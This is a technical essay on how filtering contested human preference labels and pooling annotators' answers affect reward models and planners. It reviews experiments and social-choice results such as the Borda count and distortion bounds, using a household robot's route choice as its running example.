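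A filter based on three annotators still keeps 37% of the contested trips, and 93% of those carry the majority's "yes", compared with 70% of individual answers before filtering. The model then has some evidence about the contested band, but that evidence greatly understates the opposition. This pushes the contested cases towards the majority, whereas perfect exclusion leaves them to the method's defaults. Either way, a developer who believes the filter has only cleaned the data will misread the result.

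### Why the scores drift apart

Exclusion also affects how confident the model is. For a pair in which annotators prefer A, the Bradley–Terry loss that Jin and colleagues and many others use can be written as

loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

Here Δ is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.31 when Δ is 1, 0.007 when Δ is 5 and 0.00005 when Δ is 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so if every answer favours A, no finite gap minimises it. Training pushes the scores apart until the team stops it or a penalty on large scores prevents further growth. The size of the gap then depends on the training settings rather than anything the annotators said.

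Dissenting answers prevent this. If a share *p* of the answers favour A and the rest favour B, the average loss is lowest at

Δ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

For a 70/30 split this gives a gap of 0.85, and the model correctly predicts that A wins 70% of the time. The 30% who disagree keep the gap from growing.

Keeping only the questions on which all *n* annotators agree multiplies the best-fitting gap by *n*. Among many questions where a share *p* of annotators prefer A to B, the surviving labels favour A over B in the ratio *p*ⁿ to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the logarithm of this ratio is *n* times log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With three annotators, the gap for a 70/30 question grows from 0.85 to 2.54, and the predicted chance that A wins rises from 70% to 93%. For a 90/10 question, the predicted chance rises from 90% to 99.9%.

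This may not matter if the planner only ranks options, since multiplying every score by three leaves their order unchanged. It matters when the system uses the scores for anything else. Suppose a robot asks for permission whenever its model predicts 20% to 80% approval. With a model trained on all the answers, the robot would ask before making a trip that 70% of people approve of, but a model trained only on the unanimous answers would predict 93% approval for the same trip, and the robot would go in without asking. In RLHF, inflated scores can also outweigh the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

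Perfectly excluding contested questions can make the model confident and wrong. With *w* = 2 and β = 10, the bedroom model predicts less than 1% approval for a trip that saves 1.5 minutes for 1 unit of intrusion, although 70% of people would accept it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites earlier work in which capturing disagreement improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

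### From single steps to plans

A small share of contested questions can affect most plans. If 15% of steps are contested and the steps are independent, a ten-step plan contains no contested steps with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so about 80% of ten-step plans contain at least one. The share is 56% for five-step plans and 96% for twenty-step plans.

The 15% comes from the cut in *Omni-Reward*, which concerns AI-generated text and media rather than robot actions, so it only illustrates the arithmetic. Using the 9% that *EmbodiSafety* sent for re-review would give 61%. Real steps are also not independent. A robot that enters a bedroom may take several contested steps in a row, while one that stays in the hall takes none. This clustering lowers the share of plans affected but puts more contested steps into each affected plan.

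If annotators judge whole plans, excluding contested questions could also remove long plans more often than short ones, because a long plan gives people more to disagree about. The evidence is thin. In *EmbodiSafety*, 4.9% of the examples showing a sequence went to re-review, compared with 10.9% of those showing a single moment, but the reviewers were checking whether annotations were correct rather than saying which plan they preferred.

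Planners also pick the plan with the highest predicted score, which favours plans the model overestimates. For example, a planner might compare twenty equally good plans. Ten contain only steps that annotators agreed on, and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten contain contested steps for which the model has no data, and its errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the planner will pick a contested plan more than 99% of the time, and that plan's score will be about 1.5 too high on average. Searching through more plans makes the overestimate larger.

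The errors can also count against contested plans. If the training method happens to return *w* = 3, the robot will go round whenever people disagree. The larger group then has to wait for trips they would have approved, even though the robot's behaviour looks cautious.

Even without such errors, a planner that can fine-tune its route tends to choose routes that people disagree about. Suppose the robot can keep to the edge of the bedroom or cut straight across, and that *d* units of intrusion save 6√*d* minutes. The planner maximises 6√*d* − *wd*, so it adds intrusion until one more unit would save only *w* minutes, which happens at *d* = 9/*w*². With *w* = 1 the robot causes 9 units of intrusion, and with *w* = 3 it causes 1. The chosen route therefore depends on *w*, which even perfect exclusion leaves undetermined. This affects a planner built to make fine trade-offs more than one that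 only has to avoid obvious mistakes.

### How a filtered test hides the fault

A team would normally find a gap like this by testing the model. But if the test set has gone through the same filter, it lacks the questions that would reveal the gap.

Suppose a bedroom test has equal numbers of trips with *t*/*d* below 1, between 1 and 3, and above 3, and only the middle group is contested. A model with *w* = 1 matches all the answers on the uncontested trips and 70% of those on the contested trips, so it scores 90% overall. A model with *w* = 3 matches only 30% of the contested answers and scores 77%. If the team excludes exactly the contested trips, both models score 100%. The team can then no longer see that the two models would treat the household very differently, or that each would go against what some members want.

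The headline result of *SciFi-Benchmark* covers only the 189 answers on which all three annotators agreed. With its best list of rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 95.8% of these answers, compared with 79.4% without any rules. This is good evidence that the model avoids things that all three annotators rejected, but it leaves out the contested questions about the network's shutdown and the robot's orders to crush the sprout.

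A filtered test can still be difficult. When Jin and colleagues counted ties, the best commercial model they tried in 2025 got only 66.5% of the remaining items right. A low score shows that a model misses judgements people share, but no score on a filtered test shows how it handles contested ones.

The team has already paid for the answers, so it can cheaply keep the contested questions as a separate test set and report how many there are. No model can match every answer when people disagree, so accuracy is the wrong measure for that set. The team can instead check whether the predicted approval matches the actual split, and whose answer the planner follows. Sermanet and colleagues take a step in this direction by reporting results for the science-fiction dilemmas under both a strict and a looser voting rule.

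### When exclusion is reasonable

Excluding contested questions takes little effort, needs no theory of why people disagree, and removes slips very effectively. Suppose each annotator slips 5% of the time on questions where everyone really agrees. With one annotator per question, 5% of the labels are wrong. With three annotators and a majority label, 0.7% are wrong. With three annotators and a unanimity rule, only about 0.015% of the remaining labels are wrong, but the team loses 14% of its questions. That loss may be acceptable if questions are plentiful and a wrong label could lead a robot to learn something dangerous.

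Excluding contested questions also suits rules that people really do agree on. Sermanet and colleagues give examples for ASIMOV, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A team that wants a robot to follow such rules without exception gains little from keeping a stray answer that goes against them. The same applies when annotators are checking facts or applying a written standard.

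*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data annotation, objects to treating disagreement as technical noise and argues that it is a vital signal. The arithmetic above supports a narrower claim. Some disagreement is noise, and excluding it improves the labels. But the calculation with 5% slips assumes that everyone agrees, and the votes alone can't confirm this.

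Teams can often remove careless ratings without removing the questions people disagree on. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) collected 15 ratings for each of 1,000 simulated living-room scenes, in which a robot might vacuum, carry food or start a conversation. To catch careless raters, they asked whether a child or an animal was present. They also asked people to explain their ratings. They then trained their model on individual ratings, so scenes on which people disagreed stayed in the data.

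The team could also ask a question again when the vote splits, which would clear up most of the accidental errors. The questions that still split are then much more likely to reflect different values, and the team can keep them with every answer attached.

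## Experiments that trained with and without contested questions

Dropping contested questions leaves the model with fewer training examples, and those that remain are more one-sided. Researchers can easily confuse the effects of these two changes in experiments on exclusion.

### When the unanimous set is tiny

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts, scoring toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 prompt–response pairs, or about three per pair.

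Ratings differed on about 85% of the pairs. This figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a pair as contested even if one person chose "agree" and another chose "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model, but it scores a response by how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the original model was, on a log scale. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the toxicity of the tuned models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the untuned models and an example of what each method does to three ratings.

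| Method | Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 become | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 2, 2 and 5 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | 2 or 5 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | nothing | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues don't report the sizes of the five training sets, saying only that full consensus leaves fewer examples. The label counts in the table are calculated from the number of pairs and the 85% figure. They imply that the consensus set had roughly a twentieth as many labels as the full set, though the real gap may be wider. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so if both needed unanimous ratings, and unanimity occurred independently, only about 2% of possible comparisons would remain.

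The weak result for full consensus therefore shows the effect of collecting 5,475 ratings and then discarding most of them. It doesn't show that a contested pair is more useful for training than a unanimous one. Testing that would have required another model trained on about 260 randomly chosen pairs.

The paper's main result has a similar problem. Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also supplied three times as many labels. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison because it gives one label per pair, as majority voting does. Averaging still reduced toxicity about 45% more.

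Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, just as two neutral ratings do. Its success suggests that the models benefited from the information in every rating, not necessarily from seeing that people disagreed. Majority voting discards much of this information on a five-point scale. There is no majority when two raters differ or three raters all give different answers, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

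Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they reduced the scale to yes or no but kept every non-neutral rating, toxicity fell by 0.198, more than with majority voting on the full five-point scale.

The outcome measure is also narrow. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores 85% of the time, but those scores still apply a single standard to every model. Lower scores counted as better, even though the raters disagreed about what was toxic, partly along demographic lines. A model could do well on this measure by giving bland responses. The results don't show whether keeping all ratings produced a model that reflects more people's judgements.

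### Unanimous pairs, all labels or one label

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of exclusion, which Meta ran on its social chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each pair of responses, three annotators independently judged which was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs with unanimous answers, all the labels including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

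They trained two kinds of reward model on each version. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both responses and picks one. They used two test sets, one with a randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair and one with only unanimous pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the model matched the label.

| Training data | Pointwise, random label | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, random label | Pairwise, unanimous |
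|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

Training on any of the three versions of the data improved the models by about 4 to 6 points on the unanimous test, and the trained models scored within a point of one another. Nie and colleagues conclude that data with a single label per pair can train a reward model well, because the model learns the common pattern from many noisy answers. They add that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

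The paper doesn't report the number of pairs or any error bars for this experiment. If there were 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 71% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the ranking of the three versions may be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that contested pairs hurt the models, or that removing them did much harm on questions where people agree. The unanimous set must have been smaller than the others, so each unanimous pair may have been more useful for training.

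Nie and colleagues also conclude that a good test needs unanimous labels. Their trained models barely beat the baseline on the random-label test. The researchers blame noise in the labels, but the models may also have become worse at predicting contested answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the pairs in the random-label test are unanimous, and that models do as well on them as on the unanimous test. The baseline pointwise model would then match about 54% of the labels on contested pairs, and the model trained on unanimous pairs only 51%. Under the same assumption about accuracy, almost any other share would also imply a fall, because the model trained on unanimous pairs beat the baseline by 4 points on the unanimous test but only equalled it on the random-label test.

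On the same assumption, the pairwise model trained on all labels would match 54% of the contested labels, compared with 52% for the one trained on unanimous pairs. These differences could also be due to chance, but the test on unanimous pairs couldn't detect them.

An older study also found that training on one label per item can work well. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) trained a filter to pick acceptable explanations from several that GPT-3 had written. Three people judged each explanation. One version of the filter learned from the majority verdict, and another learned from one randomly chosen verdict. The test counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three people accepted it.

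On common-sense questions, the better of two filter models picked an acceptable explanation 59.9% of the time with combined labels and 57.4% with single ones. On a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 38.7% and 38.5%. With a new group of judges, single labels did slightly better, at 36.2% against 35.0%. All figures are averages over five training runs, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the gains may not justify paying for three times as many annotations.

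This seems to conflict with the toxicity experiment, in which averaging did much better than one random rating. The type of answer may explain the difference. An average of three ratings on a five-point scale can show how toxic a response is, whereas combining three yes/no answers by majority mainly corrects careless errors. Keeping only one answer per item therefore loses more information when the answers are on a graded scale.

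### Holding the number of comparisons equal

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoided the problem of unequal training sets by building four sets of 2,000 comparisons each. They drew these from 64,832 human judgements of paired summaries of Reddit posts, using only comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement between judges, one had the lowest, one reproduced the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample.

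They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The set with the full spread of agreement produced the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate by a clear margin. The high-agreement set did worse than the mixed set even though the two were the same size. This equal size favoured exclusion, because a real team would have fewer comparisons left after filtering.

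Gooding and Mansoor attribute the result to the difference in quality between the two summaries. People agree easily when one summary is plainly bad, so a model trained only on such comparisons may learn little beyond spotting obvious faults. But 22 people split evenly on one comparison in the data, so a label for that pair is close to random. Both summaries were questions about whether to revisit childhood memories or see new places on a road trip, worded slightly differently.

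Models trained on different sets also learned to judge different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the most accurate version of each model, high-agreement training did best on factual consistency, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.35 for the mixed set. The mixed set did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on choosing relevant content (0.74 against 0.51). With the lowest-agreement set, no correlation was above 0.29. If the same holds for plans, a robot trained on unanimous questions could learn to avoid collisions but not which errand to do first.

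Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The mixed set again gave the best ROUGE scores and the lowest-agreement set the worst. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so it may miss improvements that readers would notice.

The experiment covers a single task and models that are now old, and the random set was very similar to the mixed one. Much of the disagreement was also the kind people can resolve. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers in the original project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. A household that disagrees about a robot in the bedroom may not reach agreement that way. Many comparisons in the lowest-agreement set were probably near-ties that nobody felt strongly about, so its poor result is weak evidence about disputes over values.

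### Cleaning that helped

Some teams have improved their models by discarding or changing a large share of their preference data. For contested judgements, it matters whether this removed errors or dissent.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues cleaned Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They ran eight reward models on each comparison and counted how many matched the human label. On 7% of the comparisons, no model matched the label, and on another 19%, between one and three did.

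To find out why, three new annotators judged 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement. They could also call both responses good or both bad. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys, and all eight models rejected that label.

The new annotators often overruled the labels that no model supported, and Yeh and colleagues classed 64% of these cases as mistakes. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of the cases were mistakes, while 94% came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for what counts as good enough. The samples are small, but they suggest that labels no model supports are usually errors and that disagreements between people usually have other causes.

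Yeh and colleagues based their cleaning method on this distinction. They flipped the labels that no model supported. They also removed comparisons with low model agreement from the harmlessness part of the dataset, where both responses were often bad. They kept the other low-agreement comparisons because these tended to reflect personal preferences. By their figures, the method flips about 7% of the labels and removes about 8% of the comparisons.

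They then trained a language model on the result, called HH-Clean. GPT-4o judged its responses to be as good as or better than those of a model trained on the original data for 77% of 100 prompts. Yeh and colleagues also compared several cruder methods, using another reward model to score the responses:

| Treatment of the data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original data | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that no model supports | 5.49 |
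| Flip labels that no model supports | 6.00 |
| Remove labels that fewer than four models support | 7.14 |
| HH-Clean | 7.32 |
| Flip labels that fewer than four models support | 7.40 |

The method that scored best overrode the human label whenever most of the models opposed it, which affected about a quarter of the data. This doesn't show that those human labels were wrong, because a language model trained on reward models' verdicts will naturally score well with a similar reward model, and no humans judged the final responses. The ranking therefore can't distinguish better data from data that match the scoring model's judgements. HH-Clean probably removed more errors than genuine disagreements, although for 18% of the overruled labels that the annotators examined, the disagreement arose from subjective questions, criteria or thresholds.

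In the other, much larger example, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified a small part of the data under a strict protocol, which required them, for example, to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, tested it against the human-verified ones, and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to label next.

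The second stage had no human annotators. It kept pairs whose existing label the reward model predicted with high confidence, and used further checks by models to decide what to do with other pairs.

Of the resulting reward models, the 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, it scored 70.6, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier open models. The gain was larger on a companion benchmark of questions with correct answers, from 64.4 to 75.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount of data and the quality of the curation.

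Checking facts and running code clearly remove errors. The automatic stage is harder to judge because a filter based on the model's confidence, like a unanimity rule, can't distinguish a sincere minority preference from a mistake. During the first stage, Liu and colleagues had language models tag pairs for how objective and how controversial they were. Comparing these tags for the kept and discarded pairs would help to show whether the filter removed dissent, which higher scores on benchmarks with one correct answer per question can't show.

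### What this means for a planning model

The experiments support correcting errors, but not a general rule of excluding contested questions. Cleaning labels helped most convincingly when people checked them against facts. When Gooding and Mansoor held the number of comparisons equal, training on comparisons with mixed agreement worked better than training on those with high agreement. Meta's reward models learned about as well from contradictory labels as from unanimous ones. The toxicity experiment shows that requiring unanimity on a fine scale can cause a large loss, but not how much of that loss comes from missing dissent.

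Keeping contested questions is not enough by itself. A training set made up mostly of near-ties gave the worst results. None of these experiments measured whether the trained model served people in the minority better. The tests used a single rater's standard, a unanimous label or a model's score, so a planning model could improve on all of them while ignoring the 30% of people who object to the bedroom shortcut.

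All of the experiments also concern text responses rather than multi-step plans or robot actions. The closest case is a feature of Meta's chatbots that decides when to generate an image without a user request. Nie and colleagues kept only data with high agreement on whether an image was appropriate at that point, because the decision is so subjective, but they didn't compare this with keeping the contested cases.

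A direct test for planning would be fairly simple. A team could collect answers about individual trips, then train one model on unanimous questions and another on the same number of randomly chosen questions, keeping every answer. The same planner would produce complete routes with each model, and new people from both groups would judge them. The comparison should include routes with several contested steps.

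## How pooled training favours the majority

If a contested question stays in the data, its effect on the robot still depends on how the system uses the answers. Most systems train a single scoring model on everyone's answers, and the planner chooses the option with the higher score.

In the bedroom example, 70% of people want 1 minute for each unit of intrusion and 30% want 3. If the team uses majority labels, every trip with *t*/*d* between 1 and 3 gets a "yes", because the larger group approves. The labels switch from "no" to "yes" at *t*/*d* = 1, so training sets the exchange rate *w* at 1. The larger group gets its way in every contested case, so the team would have got the same labels by asking only that group.

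Training on every individual answer may not change the route. A flexible model, which can give each kind of trip its own score, will predict 70% approval for the contested trips. The shortcut then scores higher than the longer route on all of them, so the planner takes it every time. The dissenting 30% lower the predicted approval from 100% to 70%, but the robot still behaves as if *w* were 1.

A more rigid model can learn a compromise. Suppose the score must have the form β(*t* − *wd*), and the team asks about trips that cause 1 unit of intrusion and save between 0 and 4 minutes, spread evenly. The best fit to all the answers is then *w* ≈ 1.6, which is also the household's average rate (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3). If a minute matters equally to everyone, this rate gives the household the greatest total benefit. On a trip that saves 1.5 minutes for 1 unit of intrusion, each person in the larger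 group gains the equivalent of 0.5 minutes and each person in the smaller group loses 1.5, an average loss of 0.1. A robot with *w* = 1 would still take this shortcut, but one with *w* = 1.6 would take the longer route.

The compromise depends on an even spread of questions, and nobody's actual rate is 1.6. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly argues that pooled training of chatbots serves a hypothetical "average user" who may not exist. Unlike a chatbot, which can give two people different answers, the robot can take only one route. Its choice is therefore what Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call a problem of social choice. Their examples include allocating kidneys and distributing donated food.

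### Pooled training as a voting rule

With two options, a flexible pooled score follows the majority. With three or more, it follows a different voting rule, the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't see, such as who is answering. An option's Borda count adds up the share of people who prefer it to each of the other options:

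Borda(x) = sum over every other option y of P(x preferred to y)

According to the theorem, scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited answers, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a separate score for each option.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the model fits the data best, its predicted win rate for each option, averaged over the option's rivals, equals the option's actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that option's score would improve the fit. Since the predicted average always rises with the score, an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

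Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation. Half the simulated population valued the top fifth of the options very highly, and the other half gave them no value. These options had the highest average value, but the trained scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks these options in the middle.

### Three plans for one errand

Suppose the robot has three plans, and 30% of the people affected work nights and sleep during the day.

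| Plan | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go through the bedroom | 1 | −10 | −2.3 | 1.4 |
| B: go round by the hall | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| C: leave the errand until tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A gets 70% of the votes against B and 70% against C, so its Borda count is 1.4. B gets 30% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 1.3. Training therefore ranks A first, although B is nearly as good for the larger group and far better for the smaller one. On average, A is even worse than postponing the errand. The Borda count reflects that the 30% put A last, but not how much they dislike it.

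The fitted scores also predict these people's choices poorly. They predict that A beats B 54% of the time (the true figure is 70%), A beats C 86% of the time (70%) and B beats C 84% of the time (100%). No set of three scores can match all three results. A's predicted lead over B is narrow, but a planner that picks the option with the highest score will choose A every time.

Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count tends to favour compromises to which no group strongly objects. In this example, whether it does so depends on the size of the objecting group. If the larger group's share is *p*, A's count is 2*p* and B's is 2 − *p*, so A wins only when *p* is above two-thirds. Keeping every answer would therefore protect a minority of 40% but not one of 30%.

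Majority labels offer less protection, because A then wins as soon as *p* passes one half, even though it has the highest average value only if *p* is above 99%. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

A team can't correct this by analysing the same comparisons more cleverly. Suppose the 70% valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the 30% valued A at −0.1 instead of −10. Each group would still prefer the same plan as before, so the comparisons would not change, but A would now have the higher average value, 0.67 compared with 0.37 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people simply pick the option they value more, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Their proposed method, distributional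 preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single score.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but it could leave poorer students unaware of how to pay for college.

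### How other options change the winner

Pooled training can also go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, but red has a higher Borda count, 7 to 6, because everyone prefers red to green. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore lists dissatisfied majorities among the likely effects of RLHF, alongside the loss of rare but important preferences.

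The result can change even when the team adds an option nobody wants. Suppose the planner proposes a fourth plan, D, which postpones the errand until the day after tomorrow and is worth about as little to everyone as C. Everyone prefers B to D, but only 70% prefer A to D. The counts become 2.3 for B and 2.1 for A, so B now wins although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues call this sensitivity to near-duplicates a natural problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer, and a planner that generates its own candidates could easily have the same problem. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which options count as close.

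A score with a restricted form can fail more seriously. Halpern and colleagues describe earlier work on scores that are weighted sums of an option's features, such as time saved and intrusion caused. Because the same weights have to fit every comparison, training can rank one option above another that every annotator prefers. This can't happen when each option has its own score, as the Borda theorem assumes.

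### Why people might misreport

Because the Borda count depends on full rankings, a group can sometimes get a better result by lying about the plans it likes less. In the 70/30 example, neither group can gain this way. The larger group already gets its favourite, and the smaller group already helps B as much as it can by ranking B first and A last.

With a 60/40 split, honest answers give B a count of 1.4, A 1.2 and C 0.4, so B wins. But if the larger group pretends that B is the worst plan, B drops to 0.8, C rises to 1.0 and A wins with 1.2. Each member of the larger group then gains 0.1, while each member of the smaller group loses 11. The smaller group can retaliate by pretending to like C best. C then wins with 1.4, although everyone prefers B to C.

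A single annotator among thousands has little influence and usually sees only a few pairs, so this kind of lying would take coordination. Paid annotators may also not care what the finished system does. The risk is greater in a household of four whose members all know their answers will train the robot they live with.

One advantage of majority rule, which Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, is that nobody can gain by lying if a separate yes/no vote settles each question the system will face. Each vote records only which option a person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect, and voting against a trip you want can only make that trip less likely. The proof assumes that the benefits of different decisions add up, so it doesn't cover a person who accepts one trip through the bedroom but not five in one night.

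### How far average welfare can fall

The three plans show that pooled training can miss the best average outcome, but not how large the loss can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained system delivers. A distortion of 2 means the system delivers half the average value that was possible. Their bounds on distortion are for the worst case over all possible populations.

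They assume that every option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number β multiplies the difference between the two options' values in the formula, so answers follow values more reliably when β is higher. The team has unlimited comparisons, and in the main results it draws the two options in each pair independently. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

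D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. Pooled training has a distortion of at most D², provided that nothing ties the trained system to an earlier model.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
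| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because the data can't always distinguish a few people with a lot at stake from many people with little at stake. In the proof, a small minority gives one option a value of 1 and the others 0, while the majority gives that option 0 and the others a tiny value. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can tell which option has the highest average value.

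The bounds depend heavily on the assumption that people answer more erratically when they care less. If we rescale the values of the three plans to run from 0 to 1 and set β to 5, the larger group is almost indifferent between A and B and picks A only 51% of the time, while the smaller group rejects A more than 99% of the time. Overall, A wins 36% of its comparisons with B, and pooled training ranks B first and A last. With the same values but perfectly consistent answers, A comes first. Real annotators may report even slight preferences very consistently, and pooled training would then serve the minority worse than it would at β = 5.

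Gölz and colleagues show that with RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, almost every comparison is against an option that the starting model hardly ever produces. The comparisons mostly show how the other options fare against that one, but the trained model has to choose among the others, and it can pick one that is far worse on average. A planner could have the same problem if annotators mostly compared routes with one that the robot can't take.

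In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the options people compare and those the original model produces. Without the mismatch, they find that RLHF with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This substantially supports pooled training, but only as a way to achieve high average value.

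Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using other ratings to measure the result. They used Nash learning, which trains a system to do well in head-to-head comparisons with any alternative and achieves the lowest distortion in the table. When everyone received the same policy, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28. A policy that took group membership into account reduced this to 1.08. These losses are much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow, but choosing a coffee is not a severe test.

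### When several answers are acceptable

Comparisons force people to choose even when they would be happy with either option. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes people's views look narrower than they are. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could mark any number of the responses as acceptable.

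On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted more than one response, but picking a single winner would keep only one. For example, on a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a response that gave practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, but a single-winner rule would discard it.

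The 79% is weaker evidence of hidden disagreement than it may seem. Participants judged 625 of 963 responses (65%) acceptable. At that rate, three people answering independently would produce more than one majority-backed response on about 80% of prompts, even if culture and background made no difference. The figure mainly shows that people found most responses good enough. The sample is also small. Chua and colleagues trained no model, so the study doesn't show how pooling these answers would affect one. A reward model trained on the pooled answers could still give the runner-up a high score.

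The method could still help with plans. If a team asked which of the three plans were acceptable, we would expect everyone to accept B and only 70% to accept A. The team would then learn that B, which ranks second in the comparisons, suits the whole household.

### When majority rule works

Majority rule is simple. Anyone can check the count, and a household can easily understand why the robot took a particular route. It also works well when a question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If each of 11 annotators has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right just 25% of the time. And if all 11 have watched the same misleading video of the robot, their mistakes won't be independent, so asking all of them may be little better than asking one.

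Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for pooled scores. Training ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, though this doesn't hold for some unusual distributions. Random errors in judging similar routes might come close to meeting these conditions. The three plans don't come close, because people's values for A are either 3.3 above or 7.7 below its average, while their values for B are all within 0.1 of its average.

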